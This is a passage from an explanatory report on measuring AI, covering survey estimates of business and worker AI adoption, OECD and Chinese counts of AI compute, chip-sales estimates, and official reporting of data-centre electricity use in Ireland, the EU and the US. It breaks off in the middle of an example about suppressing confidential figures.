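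So at least about 15 points must come from who answered or which firms took part. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are well placed to know what their firms do, and Bick and colleagues cite their suggestion that respondents to the US official survey may be less well informed. This may be true in the United States, but Bick and colleagues find it less convincing for the EU survey, which asks for the person in charge of ICT. In Germany, the EU survey found that 26% of firms used AI, against 65% in the executive survey. ICT managers might miss a chatbot that a sales team pays for itself, but they would probably not miss AI in so many firms.

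The type of firm in the panels may matter more. A firm whose finance director answers a central bank's questions every month without pay is probably better organised than average, and both ONS and Bick and colleagues find that better-managed firms use more AI. If the panels contain too many such firms, their rates will be too high even if every answer is correct. The ONS survey could have the same problem because its response rate is low. ONS and the Bank of England could compare the answers of firms that appear in both surveys. If the same firms gave different answers, the difference between the surveys would come from who responded within each firm. If their answers agreed, it would come from which firms took part.

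The two surveys differ much less on how adopters use AI. Adding up the executives' answers gives at least 1.9 technologies per firm using AI, averaged over the four countries, compared with 1.6 in the ONS survey. Text generation by large language models is the most common use in both.

### Workers in Europe and the United States

Bick and colleagues avoided many of these problems by asking workers in seven countries the same question at the same time: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question followed a short definition and some product names. About 5,000 people in each country answered in mid-2025 and about 3,000 in January and February 2026. In 2026, 43% of American workers said yes, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK.

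The researchers surveyed members of a commercial online panel, who are paid to take part, and weighted the answers to match each country's workforce. People who join online panels may use more technology than other workers, which would make all seven rates too high. This bias would distort the comparison between countries only if it differed from one country to another.

The 36% for British workers is far below the 55% that ONS found a few months later. The ONS figure covers all AI, not just generative AI, and includes use for education. Comparing Britain's 55% with America's 43% would wrongly put Britain ahead.

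Asking only whether people use generative AI understates the United States' lead over Europe, because the gap in time spent using it is larger. American workers spent 5.2% of their working time using generative AI, roughly twice the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy.

Bick and colleagues estimate that differences in workers' ages, education, occupations, industries and firm sizes account for 55% of the American lead. Sadun, in *Discussion of Mind the Gap*, attributes 80% of the remainder to whether employers encourage staff to use AI. By these estimates, workforce differences account for about 6 points of the 11-point gap and employer encouragement for about 4, leaving about 1 unexplained.

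These are real differences in AI use, not measurement error. If America has more office jobs suited to AI, a larger share of its workers does use it. The statistical breakdown also does not establish causes. For example, employers may encourage AI partly because their staff already use it.

The change over time is less certain than the level. Between the two rounds, the rate rose by 3.6 points in the United States and by 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy. With samples of this size, chance could move a country's rate by about 2 points. The American rise is therefore probably real, but use in the three European countries may have risen slightly more than measured or not at all.

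### Firms in Europe and the United States

Official business surveys seem to put the EU ahead of the United States in the use of AI for any purpose, but they put it behind in the use of AI in production. In 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI for any purpose, compared with 17% of US firms under the broader question that the US survey introduced that November. Before that change, both surveys produced a figure for AI used in production, which in early 2025 was 7% of firms in the United States and 4% in the EU.

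The two production figures are the fairer comparison, but they also have differences that could bias the result in either direction.

- Reference period. The US question covered only the previous two weeks, while the EU one asks about current use. This probably makes the US rate too low.
- Firm size. The US figure includes firms with fewer than ten employees. According to the St. Louis Fed, leaving them out makes no major difference to the US rate.
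- Industry. Only the US survey includes finance, which raises the US rate slightly.
- Examples. The EU question on production mentions predictive maintenance, finding defects, drones and assembly robots. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI might not recognise this as production, so the EU rate may be too low.

The last is the most serious because so many firms are in services. The 3-point lead might shrink considerably if both surveys used the same examples.

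Europe's list of technologies probably captures more AI use of any kind than the single US question. Bick and colleagues note that a US supplement in early 2024, which listed 18 technologies, found more AI use than the regular question. However, the supplement also covered the previous six months instead of two weeks, which would raise the rate regardless of the wording.

The executive survey makes countries easier to compare because its wording, list and period were nearly the same in each one. It found that 78% of American firms used AI, against 71% of British firms. The survey of workers also shows a 7-point gap between the United States and the UK, although its rates are only about half as high. Both surveys rank Germany below the UK. The surveys therefore give very different rates of AI use but the same order of countries. A bias that affects every country in a survey about equally will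 distort the level far more than the ranking, so it is safer to compare countries within one survey than to take each country's figure from a different one.

### Countries outside the EU system

The OECD publishes a model survey of ICT use by businesses that countries outside the EU can adapt, but no law requires them to ask the same questions in the same year. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey every six months and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The expanded survey could give those countries comparable figures sooner than an agreement between statistical offices would, but it depends on continued funding and on the organisations that run the panels.

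Even their survey doesn't weight firms the same way in every country. The rates for the United States, the UK and Germany weight firms by employment, but the Australian rate, based on 602 firms, counts each firm equally. In the British data, a firm with ten times as many workers as another is about 7 percentage points more likely to use AI. The difference in weighting alone could explain why Australia's rate of 59% is 6 points below Germany's.

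## Counting AI compute: the OECD's cloud map and China's national total

In *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), the OECD found that no country had sufficient data on its own AI compute, even though AI chips are physical objects and counting them should be easier than asking managers whether their firms use AI. The OECD has since begun to map where cloud companies rent out AI chips, but the map does not show how many chips there are. China's industry ministry publishes a national total in arithmetic operations per second, which depends heavily on how officials define computing power.

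### How the OECD builds its map

The method comes from *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, a paper the OECD prepared with researchers from Oxford University Innovation. It covers only the public cloud, meaning computers that companies rent on demand to any customer. Small firms, universities and public agencies can use these computers, and the companies have to publish what they offer to sell it.

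In the current version, the OECD proceeds in five steps:

1. A program queries each cloud provider's public interface, which customers' own software also uses to order machines.
2. It retrieves a list of the provider's regions and availability zones. A zone is the smallest location a customer can choose, and may contain several data centres. A region contains one or more zones.
3. For each zone, it records the types of machine for rent and the chip model in each.
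4. The OECD assigns each chip model to one of four tiers. Tier 1 chips can train AI models, fine-tune them and run them. Tier 2 chips can fine-tune and run models, Tier 3 chips can only run them, and Tier 4 chips can do none of these.
5. Each zone receives the tier of the best chip it offers. Zones without any such chips form a separate category.

A zone that rents out Nvidia's T4 and A10 chips, for example, is in Tier 2 because of the A10. If the provider adds a single machine with Nvidia's more powerful H100, the zone moves to Tier 1. The OECD calculates the share of each country's zones in each tier.

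A 2023 pilot study used an earlier version of the method, based on cloud regions. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that the pilot found 187 regions belonging to six providers in 39 economies, and that 101 of the regions were in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had public cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and another four had chips suitable only for running them. The remaining 21 members had no public cloud AI compute from these six providers.

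The method is cheap and anyone can check it. It also avoids the confidentiality problems of business surveys, because the OECD collects only what the providers have already published.

### What the map leaves out

The most important omission is the number of chips. Providers publish which chip models they offer in each zone, but not how many chips they have. Two countries with one zone each would both have 100% of their zones in Tier 1, even if one had eight H100s for rent and the other had 100,000. The OECD acknowledges this limitation and hopes to add estimates of data-centre capacity and electricity use, which would give some idea of scale.

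The map also omits chips that companies keep for their own use and chips in government computing centres. These include some of the world's largest concentrations of AI compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in May 2026 Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio had computing power equal to 760,000 H100s. The OECD's map would leave out Prometheus because Meta uses it itself, but would include a zone with a single rentable H100.

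Despite these omissions, a start-up that wants to rent an AI chip in its own country, perhaps because the law requires its data to stay there, can use the map to check whether any of the covered providers offers one. But a finance ministry can't use it to judge whether the country has enough chips, or how its stock compares with a neighbour's.

The OECD also doesn't query every cloud provider. The automated version covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and the Swiss company Exoscale. The OECD plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Huawei's absence creates a break in the series, because it was one of the six providers in the pilot. A country whose only cloud region belonged to Huawei would have appeared in the 2023 results but not in the current ones, even if nothing there had changed.

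### From regions to zones

The move from regions to zones is another break in the series. Suppose country A has one cloud region with three zones, and country B has three regions with one zone each. In each country, one zone offers H100s and the other two have no AI chips.

| | Tier 1 share, counting regions | Tier 1 share, counting zones |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
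| Country B | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |

Country A is far ahead in a count of regions, but the two countries are equal in a count of zones. When the OECD switches from regions to zones, A's share appears to fall by two thirds, although neither country's chips have changed.

Zones give a more detailed picture, but each provider decides how to divide its data centres into zones, and a zone may contain one building or several. A provider that splits a zone in two adds to a country's count without installing any hardware. The share of zones in Tier 1 can also fall when a country gains computing power, for instance if a provider opens a new zone with only ordinary servers.

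This break would be fairly easy to repair. Every zone belongs to a region, so the OECD could give each region the highest tier found in any of its zones and continue the old series alongside the new one. To compare the results fairly with the pilot, it would also have to count only the same six providers. The OECD's *AI Compute* overview page still describes the method as a count of regions, so readers could easily compare the old and new figures without noticing that the method had changed.

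According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, a later study using the same method found 225 cloud regions, of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training. The pilot's count of 39 economies includes those whose cloud regions had no AI chips, so the lower figure of 33 does not mean that six economies lost their AI compute. The increase from 187 regions to 225 is also hard to interpret, because the later study covered nine providers instead of six.

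### How the tiers age

The tiers describe what a chip can do, but the work people expect of AI chips keeps growing. The OECD's current Tier 1 includes both Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its B300, released in 2025, which is about seven times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. A country whose cloud providers offer nothing newer than the A100 therefore ranks as high as one with the latest chips, even though training a leading model on A100s would be slow and expensive.

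The OECD places Nvidia's P100 in its lowest tier, Tier 4, among chips "not capable of AI workloads". "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained its models on eight P100s. The chip is as capable as it was then, but it is in Tier 4 because AI work now requires more powerful chips. By the same reasoning, the A100 will eventually have to leave Tier 1.

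If the tiers stayed unchanged, Tier 1 would eventually show only which countries once received good chips. Raising the requirements would create a break in series, and a country could drop to Tier 2 without losing any chips. The OECD could publish results under both a fixed year's tiers and the current ones. It has recorded the chip models in each zone, so it can reclassify old results, as Eurostat did when the EU's industrial classification changed.

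Some placements are already uncertain. The published list puts Google's TPU v3 in both Tier 1 and Tier 2. This may be a mistake, but a zone whose best chip is the TPU v3 could fall in either tier, depending on which entry the OECD applied.

### China's total

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has published national totals of computing power for several years, measured in EFLOPS (a billion billion arithmetic operations per second). The ministry usually announces the figures in speeches or at press conferences, with little explanation of how it compiled them. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), has explained its own estimates more fully in a series of white papers on a computing power index.

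CAICT divides computing power into three kinds by the type of machine. Basic computing comes from servers with ordinary processors. "Intelligent" computing comes from servers with chips that speed up AI work, such as graphics processors (GPUs). Supercomputing comes from high-performance machines, which are mostly used for science. For the first two, CAICT starts from sales:

Computing power = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped × their average speed)

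For supercomputers it uses published rankings of the fastest machines.

"Intelligent" therefore describes the hardware, not how people use it. A GPU counts in full even if it renders films or has never been switched on. CAICT's definition also includes FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure for a particular task, whereas the OECD puts them in Tier 4.

The ministry's totals concern data centres in use, so they differ from CAICT's. The table gives the main published figures up to mid-2025.

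| Date | Source | Total | Intelligent computing | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | CAICT | 302 EFLOPS | 178.5 EFLOPS | 32-bit |
| End of 2022 | Ministry | 180 EFLOPS | – | 32-bit |
| End of 2023 | Ministry | 230 EFLOPS | 70 EFLOPS | 32-bit |
| End of 2024 | Government figures | 280 EFLOPS | 90 EFLOPS | 32-bit |
| Mid-2025 | Ministry | – | 788 EFLOPS | 16-bit |

CAICT's figure for intelligent computing at the end of 2022 is more than twice the ministry's figure for a year later. CAICT adds up shipments, so its total includes servers that were still in warehouses, stood in ordinary offices or had already broken down. Because the two figures differ in scope, comparing them would wrongly suggest that China's AI compute fell by more than half in 2023.

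The jump between the end of 2024 and mid-2025 is even more misleading. The mid-2025 figure for intelligent computing is almost nine times the earlier one, but it assumes a lower numerical precision.

### Why precision changes the total

The precision of a calculation is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Scientific computing often needs 32 or 64 bits. Neural networks tolerate small rounding errors, so developers mostly train them with 16 bits or fewer. Modern AI chips have special circuits that do this lower-precision arithmetic much faster than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

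Nvidia rates the main version of the H100 at 67 trillion operations per second (67 TFLOPS) for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and about 989 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic on its specialised circuits. A data centre with 10,000 of them therefore has a capacity of 0.67 EFLOPS at 32 bits but 9.9 EFLOPS at 16 bits (one EFLOPS is a million TFLOPS).

| How the H100 is rated | One chip | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
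| Ordinary 32-bit | 67 TFLOPS | 0.67 EFLOPS |
| TF32, a reduced form of 32-bit | 495 TFLOPS | 4.9 EFLOPS |
| 16-bit | 989 TFLOPS | 9.9 EFLOPS |
| 8-bit | 1,979 TFLOPS | 19.8 EFLOPS |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 3,958 TFLOPS | 39.6 EFLOPS |

The highest total is 59 times the lowest for the same chips. Totals labelled "32-bit" can still differ sevenfold, because Nvidia's TF32 format stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them with fewer. The last row assumes the chip can skip a fixed pattern of zeros in the data, which few developers arrange for.

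A single conversion factor would not correct China's series, because the ratio of the 16-bit rating to the 32-bit rating varies by chip. It is about 15 for the H100 but only about three for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A stock that included both could easily have an average ratio of nine, and the whole increase from 90 to 788 EFLOPS would then come from the change of precision. If the average ratio was six, AI compute grew by about half in those six months.

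The ministry could resolve this by publishing the number of chips of each model. Anyone could then calculate the total at any numerical precision, for past and current years.

Publishing these numbers would be politically difficult because it would show how many restricted American chips China has. In any country where one or two companies own most of the chips, even a national total could also reveal a company's capacity to its rivals.

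### Idle and double-counted chips

A total in EFLOPS measures the speed the chips could reach, not how much work they do. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* described Chinese local governments and investors that had rushed to build AI data centres and then found few customers. It cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the newly built computing resources were unused. That figure did not come from a survey. It also left out the large internet companies that run their own data centres, so the unused share for the whole country was probably lower.

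The ministry's total includes idle chips, just as a factory's capacity includes machines that are not running, so it is a poor measure of AI activity. If half of the 788 EFLOPS was idle in mid-2025, China could then have doubled its use of AI in a year without any change in the total. Chinese officials also count the tokens that the country's models process, and that count would reflect the increase directly.

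China's national total would be wrong if it counted the same chips twice. This could happen when a cloud company leases chips in another firm's data centre and both firms report them. Several cities have also set up platforms that pool spare capacity from elsewhere and offer it under their own name. The ministry has not published enough detail for outsiders to check how much double counting the total contains.

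Officials also had a reason to count generously. A government plan of October 2023 set a national target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, and local authorities announced their own targets. This does not prove that anyone inflated the figures, but nobody had a strong reason to remove a doubtful data centre from the list.

### Estimates from chip sales

Epoch AI starts from the companies that design the chips. There are few enough of them to make the work manageable, but most don't publish how many chips they sell. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by Josh You, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman (2025), explains how Epoch AI infers the numbers.

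For Nvidia and AMD, they divide estimated revenue from AI chips by estimated prices. AMD's MI300X, for instance, sold for $10,000 to $15,000, so $1 billion of sales could represent 67,000 to 100,000 chips. For Google's TPUs, they estimate what Google pays its supplier Broadcom and divide that by an estimated price per chip.

Satellite images and company statements suggest that two Amazon campuses in Indiana and Mississippi contained about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at the start of 2026. Other evidence suggests that this was around half of the total, so the researchers estimated 2.5 million overall, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

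The estimates for Huawei depend on outside analysts, who disagree widely. For 2025, the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000 Ascend chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. The researchers chose 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis published far more detail. They suggested that the Commerce Department might have counted only chips made entirely within China. They converted the 800,000 chips into 530,000 "H100 equivalents", with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range excludes the Commerce Department's figure, so it does not account for the possibility that they relied on the wrong source.

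An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one H100, with each chip rated at its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents around the end of 2025. The unit is easier to picture than EFLOPS, and it at least specifies the numerical precision. But cumulative sales include chips as soon as they are sold, which may be months before anyone installs them.

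The figures allow a rough check on the Chinese total. At 16-bit precision, 788 EFLOPS equals about 800,000 H100s. If the world's stock grew at its average rate since 2022, it was about 8 million H100 equivalents in mid-2025, and China had about 10% of it. Epoch AI's separate estimate of China's share, which comes from customs records and domestic production, is also about 10%. The agreement is encouraging, though errors in several of these numbers could have cancelled out. The 32-bit figures can't be checked this way because Epoch AI doesn't rate chips at that precision.

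Growth rates, like levels, need to be compared with care. In October 2026, Juniewicz and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reported that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reported growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The difference doesn't by itself show a slowdown, because the newer figure describes quarterly additions and the older one describes the whole stock. The periods also differ, and only the older figure covers 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold.

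There is better evidence of a slowdown within each series. Additions grew sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, compared with the earlier average of 3.3-fold.

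Li's main result is that the same chips gained much more capacity to run AI agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. Running a large model often depends less on arithmetic than on how fast a chip can move data from its memory and exchange it with other chips. An index that includes these features rose 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. A national total in FLOPS, at any numerical precision, would miss this improvement. But the builders of an index have to choose a typical workload, and that choice will become outdated as people use AI differently.

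### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

A national total also needs a rule for which chips belong to a country. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) separate three questions: how much AI compute is in a country, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. They studied nine cloud providers that together hold about 70% of the world market. If a French ministry rents H100s in Paris from Amazon, for example, the compute is French by location but American by ownership and by supplier.

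Both the OECD and China count AI compute by location. The OECD gives several reasons: chips close to users respond faster, data centres bring jobs and investment, and a government can enforce its rules on equipment within its borders. Ownership matters too, because a foreign owner may have to obey its own government's orders about who can use the chips.

Two estimates of where AI compute is located both put most of it in the United States and a much smaller share in China. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which lists individual large systems instead of tracing shipments, found about 75% in the United States and 15% in China. The figures for China could differ because of their dates, the selection of systems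 or errors in either source.

Neither these figures nor the framework of Hawkins and colleagues shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that many systems are available remotely, so their users may be anywhere. Epoch AI's list of large data centres records owners and users separately, and some examples show how far location, ownership and use can diverge.

| Data centre | Location | Owner | Users |
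|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 (UAE) | OpenAI (US) |
| Lake Mariner | United States | Fluidstack (UK-founded) | Anthropic (US), G42 (UAE) |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale (UK) | Microsoft (US) |
| Nusajaya | Malaysia | not stated | not stated |

Stargate UAE will count towards the Emirates' compute, although its listed user is an American company. The Emirati company G42, meanwhile, uses chips in New York State. Microsoft is a cloud provider, so the final users of the chips in Portugal may be its customers in many other countries. The Malaysian site is a large gap in the data, because Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 280,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026, about a third of what China reported for its whole territory in mid-2025.

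A statistical office could treat compute much as it treats R&D, counting chips where they are located and also recording the owner's country and the main users' countries. Data-centre operators know their direct customers, but those customers may resell the capacity, so even a compulsory survey would measure ownership more reliably than final use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China after the United States tightened export controls. This comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may not match their real performance. Two countries with the same total in EFLOPS could therefore get different amounts of work from their chips, depending on the software and networks that connect them.

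### Why compute can't stand in for capability

A country's chips are an unreliable measure of how advanced its AI is, even though more compute has generally allowed developers to build more capable models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable in the world at the time, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

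That is a small number beside the world's stock of chips. If the 15 million H100 equivalents ran at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in under five hours. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would need about 290 days, and 100,000 would need about a month. By this measure many countries have enough chips to train a leading model, but very few have a developer that knows how to do it. Developers use most of their compute for other work, such as serving customers and running the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

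Inferring compute from capability works no better. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outsiders assumed that a strong model had taken a lot of compute to train. Anthropic has the most reliable information about this, but it also has an interest in how efficient it appears, because it competes with other companies for chips and investors.

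Kaplan's article discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI had published its figures in November, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Loss describes the model itself, so it reflects better algorithms as well as additional compute. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Also, only the developer can measure the loss of an unreleased model.

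The link between compute and capability is even weaker for countries. Firms and households in the 21 OECD members where the pilot found no AI chips could still use models trained and run abroad, including the most capable ones on the market.

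## Data-centre electricity: reporting in Ireland, the European Union and the United States

A kilowatt-hour is the same unit for every chip and in every year, and electricity companies already measure their customers' use to bill them. Electricity figures therefore avoid the disagreements over numerical precision that make totals in FLOPS hard to compare. The data are difficult to get because a few very large operators use most of the electricity, and many prefer to keep the amount private. Ireland takes its figures from meter records, the European Union requires operators to report, and the United States has proposed a national survey after several voluntary pilots.

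### Ireland's meter records

Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) puts their consumption at 7,663 gigawatt-hours (GWh, each a million kilowatt-hours) out of a national total of 32,986. They used 10% more than in 2024, while all other customers used 2% more. Data centres have accounted for about three quarters of the growth in metered consumption since 2015.

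No operator filled in a form for these figures. ESB Networks, which runs the distribution network, gives CSO quarterly data for every connection to the mains. The tariff codes don't show which customers are data centres, so CSO has to find them among about 2.6 million meters. CSO's *Background Notes* describe the main searches:

- For meters above 0.5 GWh a year, staff look for the names and aliases of known data centres, and for customers in certain business parks.
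- They examine every meter above 1 GWh a year.
- They check what kind of business each of the network's "Large Energy Users" is in.

The CSO points out that there is no agreed definition of a data centre. In practice, it looks for sites that use a lot of electricity but have few employees and no other explanation for their consumption, such as being a cement works. This method is better at identifying a warehouse full of servers than a university's server room, which may share a meter with lecture halls.

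Leaving out small sites makes little difference to the total. A site that uses 1 GWh a year draws about 114 kilowatts (kW) on average, and omitting a hundred of them would lower the 2025 figure by 1.3%. CSO can also correct its list of meters and apply the new list to old readings, so a correction need not cause a break in series. The quarterly figures in CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) add up to 6,969 GWh for 2024, and a year later CSO put the total for 2024 at 6,973 GWh.

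A more serious omission is the electricity that operators generate on site, which never passes through a mains meter. If more data centres install gas engines, the Irish series will understate their consumption by a growing amount. Some meter readings are also estimates, and the CSO's quality report, *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024 SIMS Report* (2025), notes that the data file does not mark which ones.

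### Mandatory reports in the European Union

According to the European Commission, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 applies to data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that this covers the networks, servers and storage equipment in the computer room. It therefore excludes cooling. Equipment running constantly at 500 kW would use 4.4 GWh a year, well above the level at which the CSO starts looking for data centres.

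DatacenterDynamics' *Emissions reporting scheme for European data centers approved* lists the data operators report, including floor area, installed power, data volumes, energy consumption, temperature settings, reuse of waste heat, water and renewable energy. Operators also report power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.5, a site uses half a unit of energy on cooling and other overheads for every unit its IT equipment uses. None of the reported data separates AI from other computing.

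The first deadline moved from May to 15 September 2024, and since 2025 operators have had to report by 15 May on the previous calendar year. The number of reports doesn't show how complete these first rounds were, because operators can file reports with missing or wrong indicators. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a review of the scheme, therefore counts the valid data points for each indicator and recommends improvements to the reporting. Unless the Commission adjusts for missing sites, a total from these rounds covers only the operators that reported, so it is a minimum for the EU.

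In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers in rented space, so the operator knows how much electricity a room uses but not necessarily what the equipment can do. Before the first reporting round, DIGITALEUROPE (2024), an industry association, asked for leniency on the performance indicators and for clarity about what colocation operators would be able to disclose.

Under the energy efficiency directive behind the scheme, operators must publish information about their own sites, and the Commission's database holds it in aggregated form, according to the European Commission's explanatory text. The aggregates cover the EU and individual countries, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the trade association EUDCA. Operators can seek exemptions for their own data. In Denmark, they can apply to the Danish Energy Agency if they can cite a national or EU law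 that justifies an exemption, under rules in the legal database Retsinformation.

The definitions are already changing. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2026), dated March 2026, proposes a rating scheme for data centres, and its annexes redefine a site's location and the date it began operating. The new definition of location refers to a "building or site". If an operator that had reported three buildings as one site began reporting them separately, the recorded number of data centres would rise by two without any change in electricity use. If each building had less than 500 kW of equipment, all three could drop out of the statistics.

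### The American pilots

The United States has no federal register of data centres, and some owners conceal their locations, according to Pew Research Center. The industry database Data Center Map lists more than 4,000 data centres in the country, including some still under development. A survey therefore has no reliable sampling frame.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) approached 50 data-centre buildings for a pilot alongside its 2018 survey of commercial buildings, but only nine responded, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). EIA's *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) concluded that valid estimates would need both a high-quality sampling frame and the industry's cooperation. In 2024 EIA used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, but stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed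 and invasive, as Kearney reported for Reuters.

EIA then returned to voluntary pilots. In March 2026 it launched web surveys in Texas and Washington State, and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data centre. In April it told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter that the results would not be official statistics and were meant to improve the questions for a mandatory survey (EIA, 2026). It planned more pilots in at least three other states and expected to finish them all by 30 September.

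EIA does not appear to have published results from the 2026 pilots by the end of November. The main published finding still comes from the earlier pilot, which found that most operators don't answer voluntary questions. In Texas, fewer than a third of companies answered a state survey of data centres' water use, as Martinez (2026) reported in *Most data centers ignore Texas surveys about their water use*. Low response does more damage in surveys of data centres than in surveys of small businesses, where one missing shop hardly affects the estimate. One missing cloud company could remove a large part of the national total, and there may be no similar company from which to estimate its use.

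By early December 2026, EIA had not launched a mandatory national survey. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of data centres with at least 1 megawatt (1,000 kW) of IT design capacity. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each spending almost nine hours on the form, and wants to start in 2027. The notice does not state whether responses would be mandatory. Public comments are open until 26 January 2027.

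The American and European thresholds differ in size and in what they measure. The American one is based on the power a data centre is designed for, and the European one on the power of the equipment installed. Only the American survey would cover a new building designed for 2 MW but with just 300 kW of equipment installed, while a full data centre designed for 800 kW would fall only under the European scheme.

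| | Ireland | European Union | United States (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Meter records | Operators' reports | Operators' survey answers |
| Threshold | 0.5 or 1 GWh a year, depending on the search | 500 kW of installed IT equipment | 1,000 kW of IT design capacity |
| Must operators report? | No need to | Yes | Not stated |
| Published figures | National, by year and quarter | EU and national aggregates, plus operators' own disclosures | National aggregates |

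The United States may also move closer to the Irish method. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would require EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, which electricity suppliers already file. If the report is right, suppliers could give EIA consumption data for data centres that do not respond to its survey, and perhaps the survey frame that EIA has lacked since 2018.

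For now, the US figures come from models. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh, each 1,000 GWh) in 2023, or 4.4% of US electricity. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) combined planned equipment shipments with estimates of each device's consumption and simulations of cooling. It projected 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, with a range from 9.5% to 15.3%. That range spans 5.8 percentage points, more than the whole 2023 share, although much of it reflects uncertainty about the future that no survey could remove.

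A national share also hides local concentrations. Hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, use 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states, according to *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026).

### What statistics laws protect

Statistical offices generally cannot publish each operator's electricity use. Under Article 20 of EU Regulation 223/2009, they may use confidential data only for statistics unless the respondent has unambiguously agreed to another use. They must protect the data by legal, technical and organisational means, and their staff must keep it secret even after leaving their jobs. They may publish a result that could identify a respondent only in exceptional cases, such as when the respondent has clearly agreed. In Ireland, the Statistics Act 1993 also bars the CSO from passing identifiable details to other government departments.

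In the United States, Title 13 of the US Code allows the Census Bureau to use survey answers only for statistics. The Bureau may not publish anything that identifies a particular business's data, and only sworn staff may see individual answers. Title 13 does not cover the Energy Information Administration (EIA), but EIA can promise confidentiality under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Once an agency makes that promise, it may use the data only for statistics and needs the respondent's informed consent to disclose identifiable answers for any other purpose. Under either law, an employee who wilfully discloses protected data can be imprisoned for up to five years.

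These protections limit what a survey can achieve. In March 2026 seven technology companies pledged to supply or pay for the electricity their data centres need. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) argued for mandatory reporting partly to ensure that they keep this promise. But EIA could not use answers collected under CIPSEA to check up on a named company, because that is not a statistical purpose. A regulator would need separate powers to collect the same data.

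The EU's data-centre scheme comes from energy law, which starts from publication and allows exemptions. Statistics law starts from secrecy and allows exceptions.

### Why one blank leads to others

An office that suppresses one figure usually has to suppress others too, as with the US figures on AI R&D. Suppose it has these figures for electricity use, in GWh, and the East has only one cloud company.

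| Region | Cloud companies | Colocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| West | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| South | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 80 | 85 | 165 |

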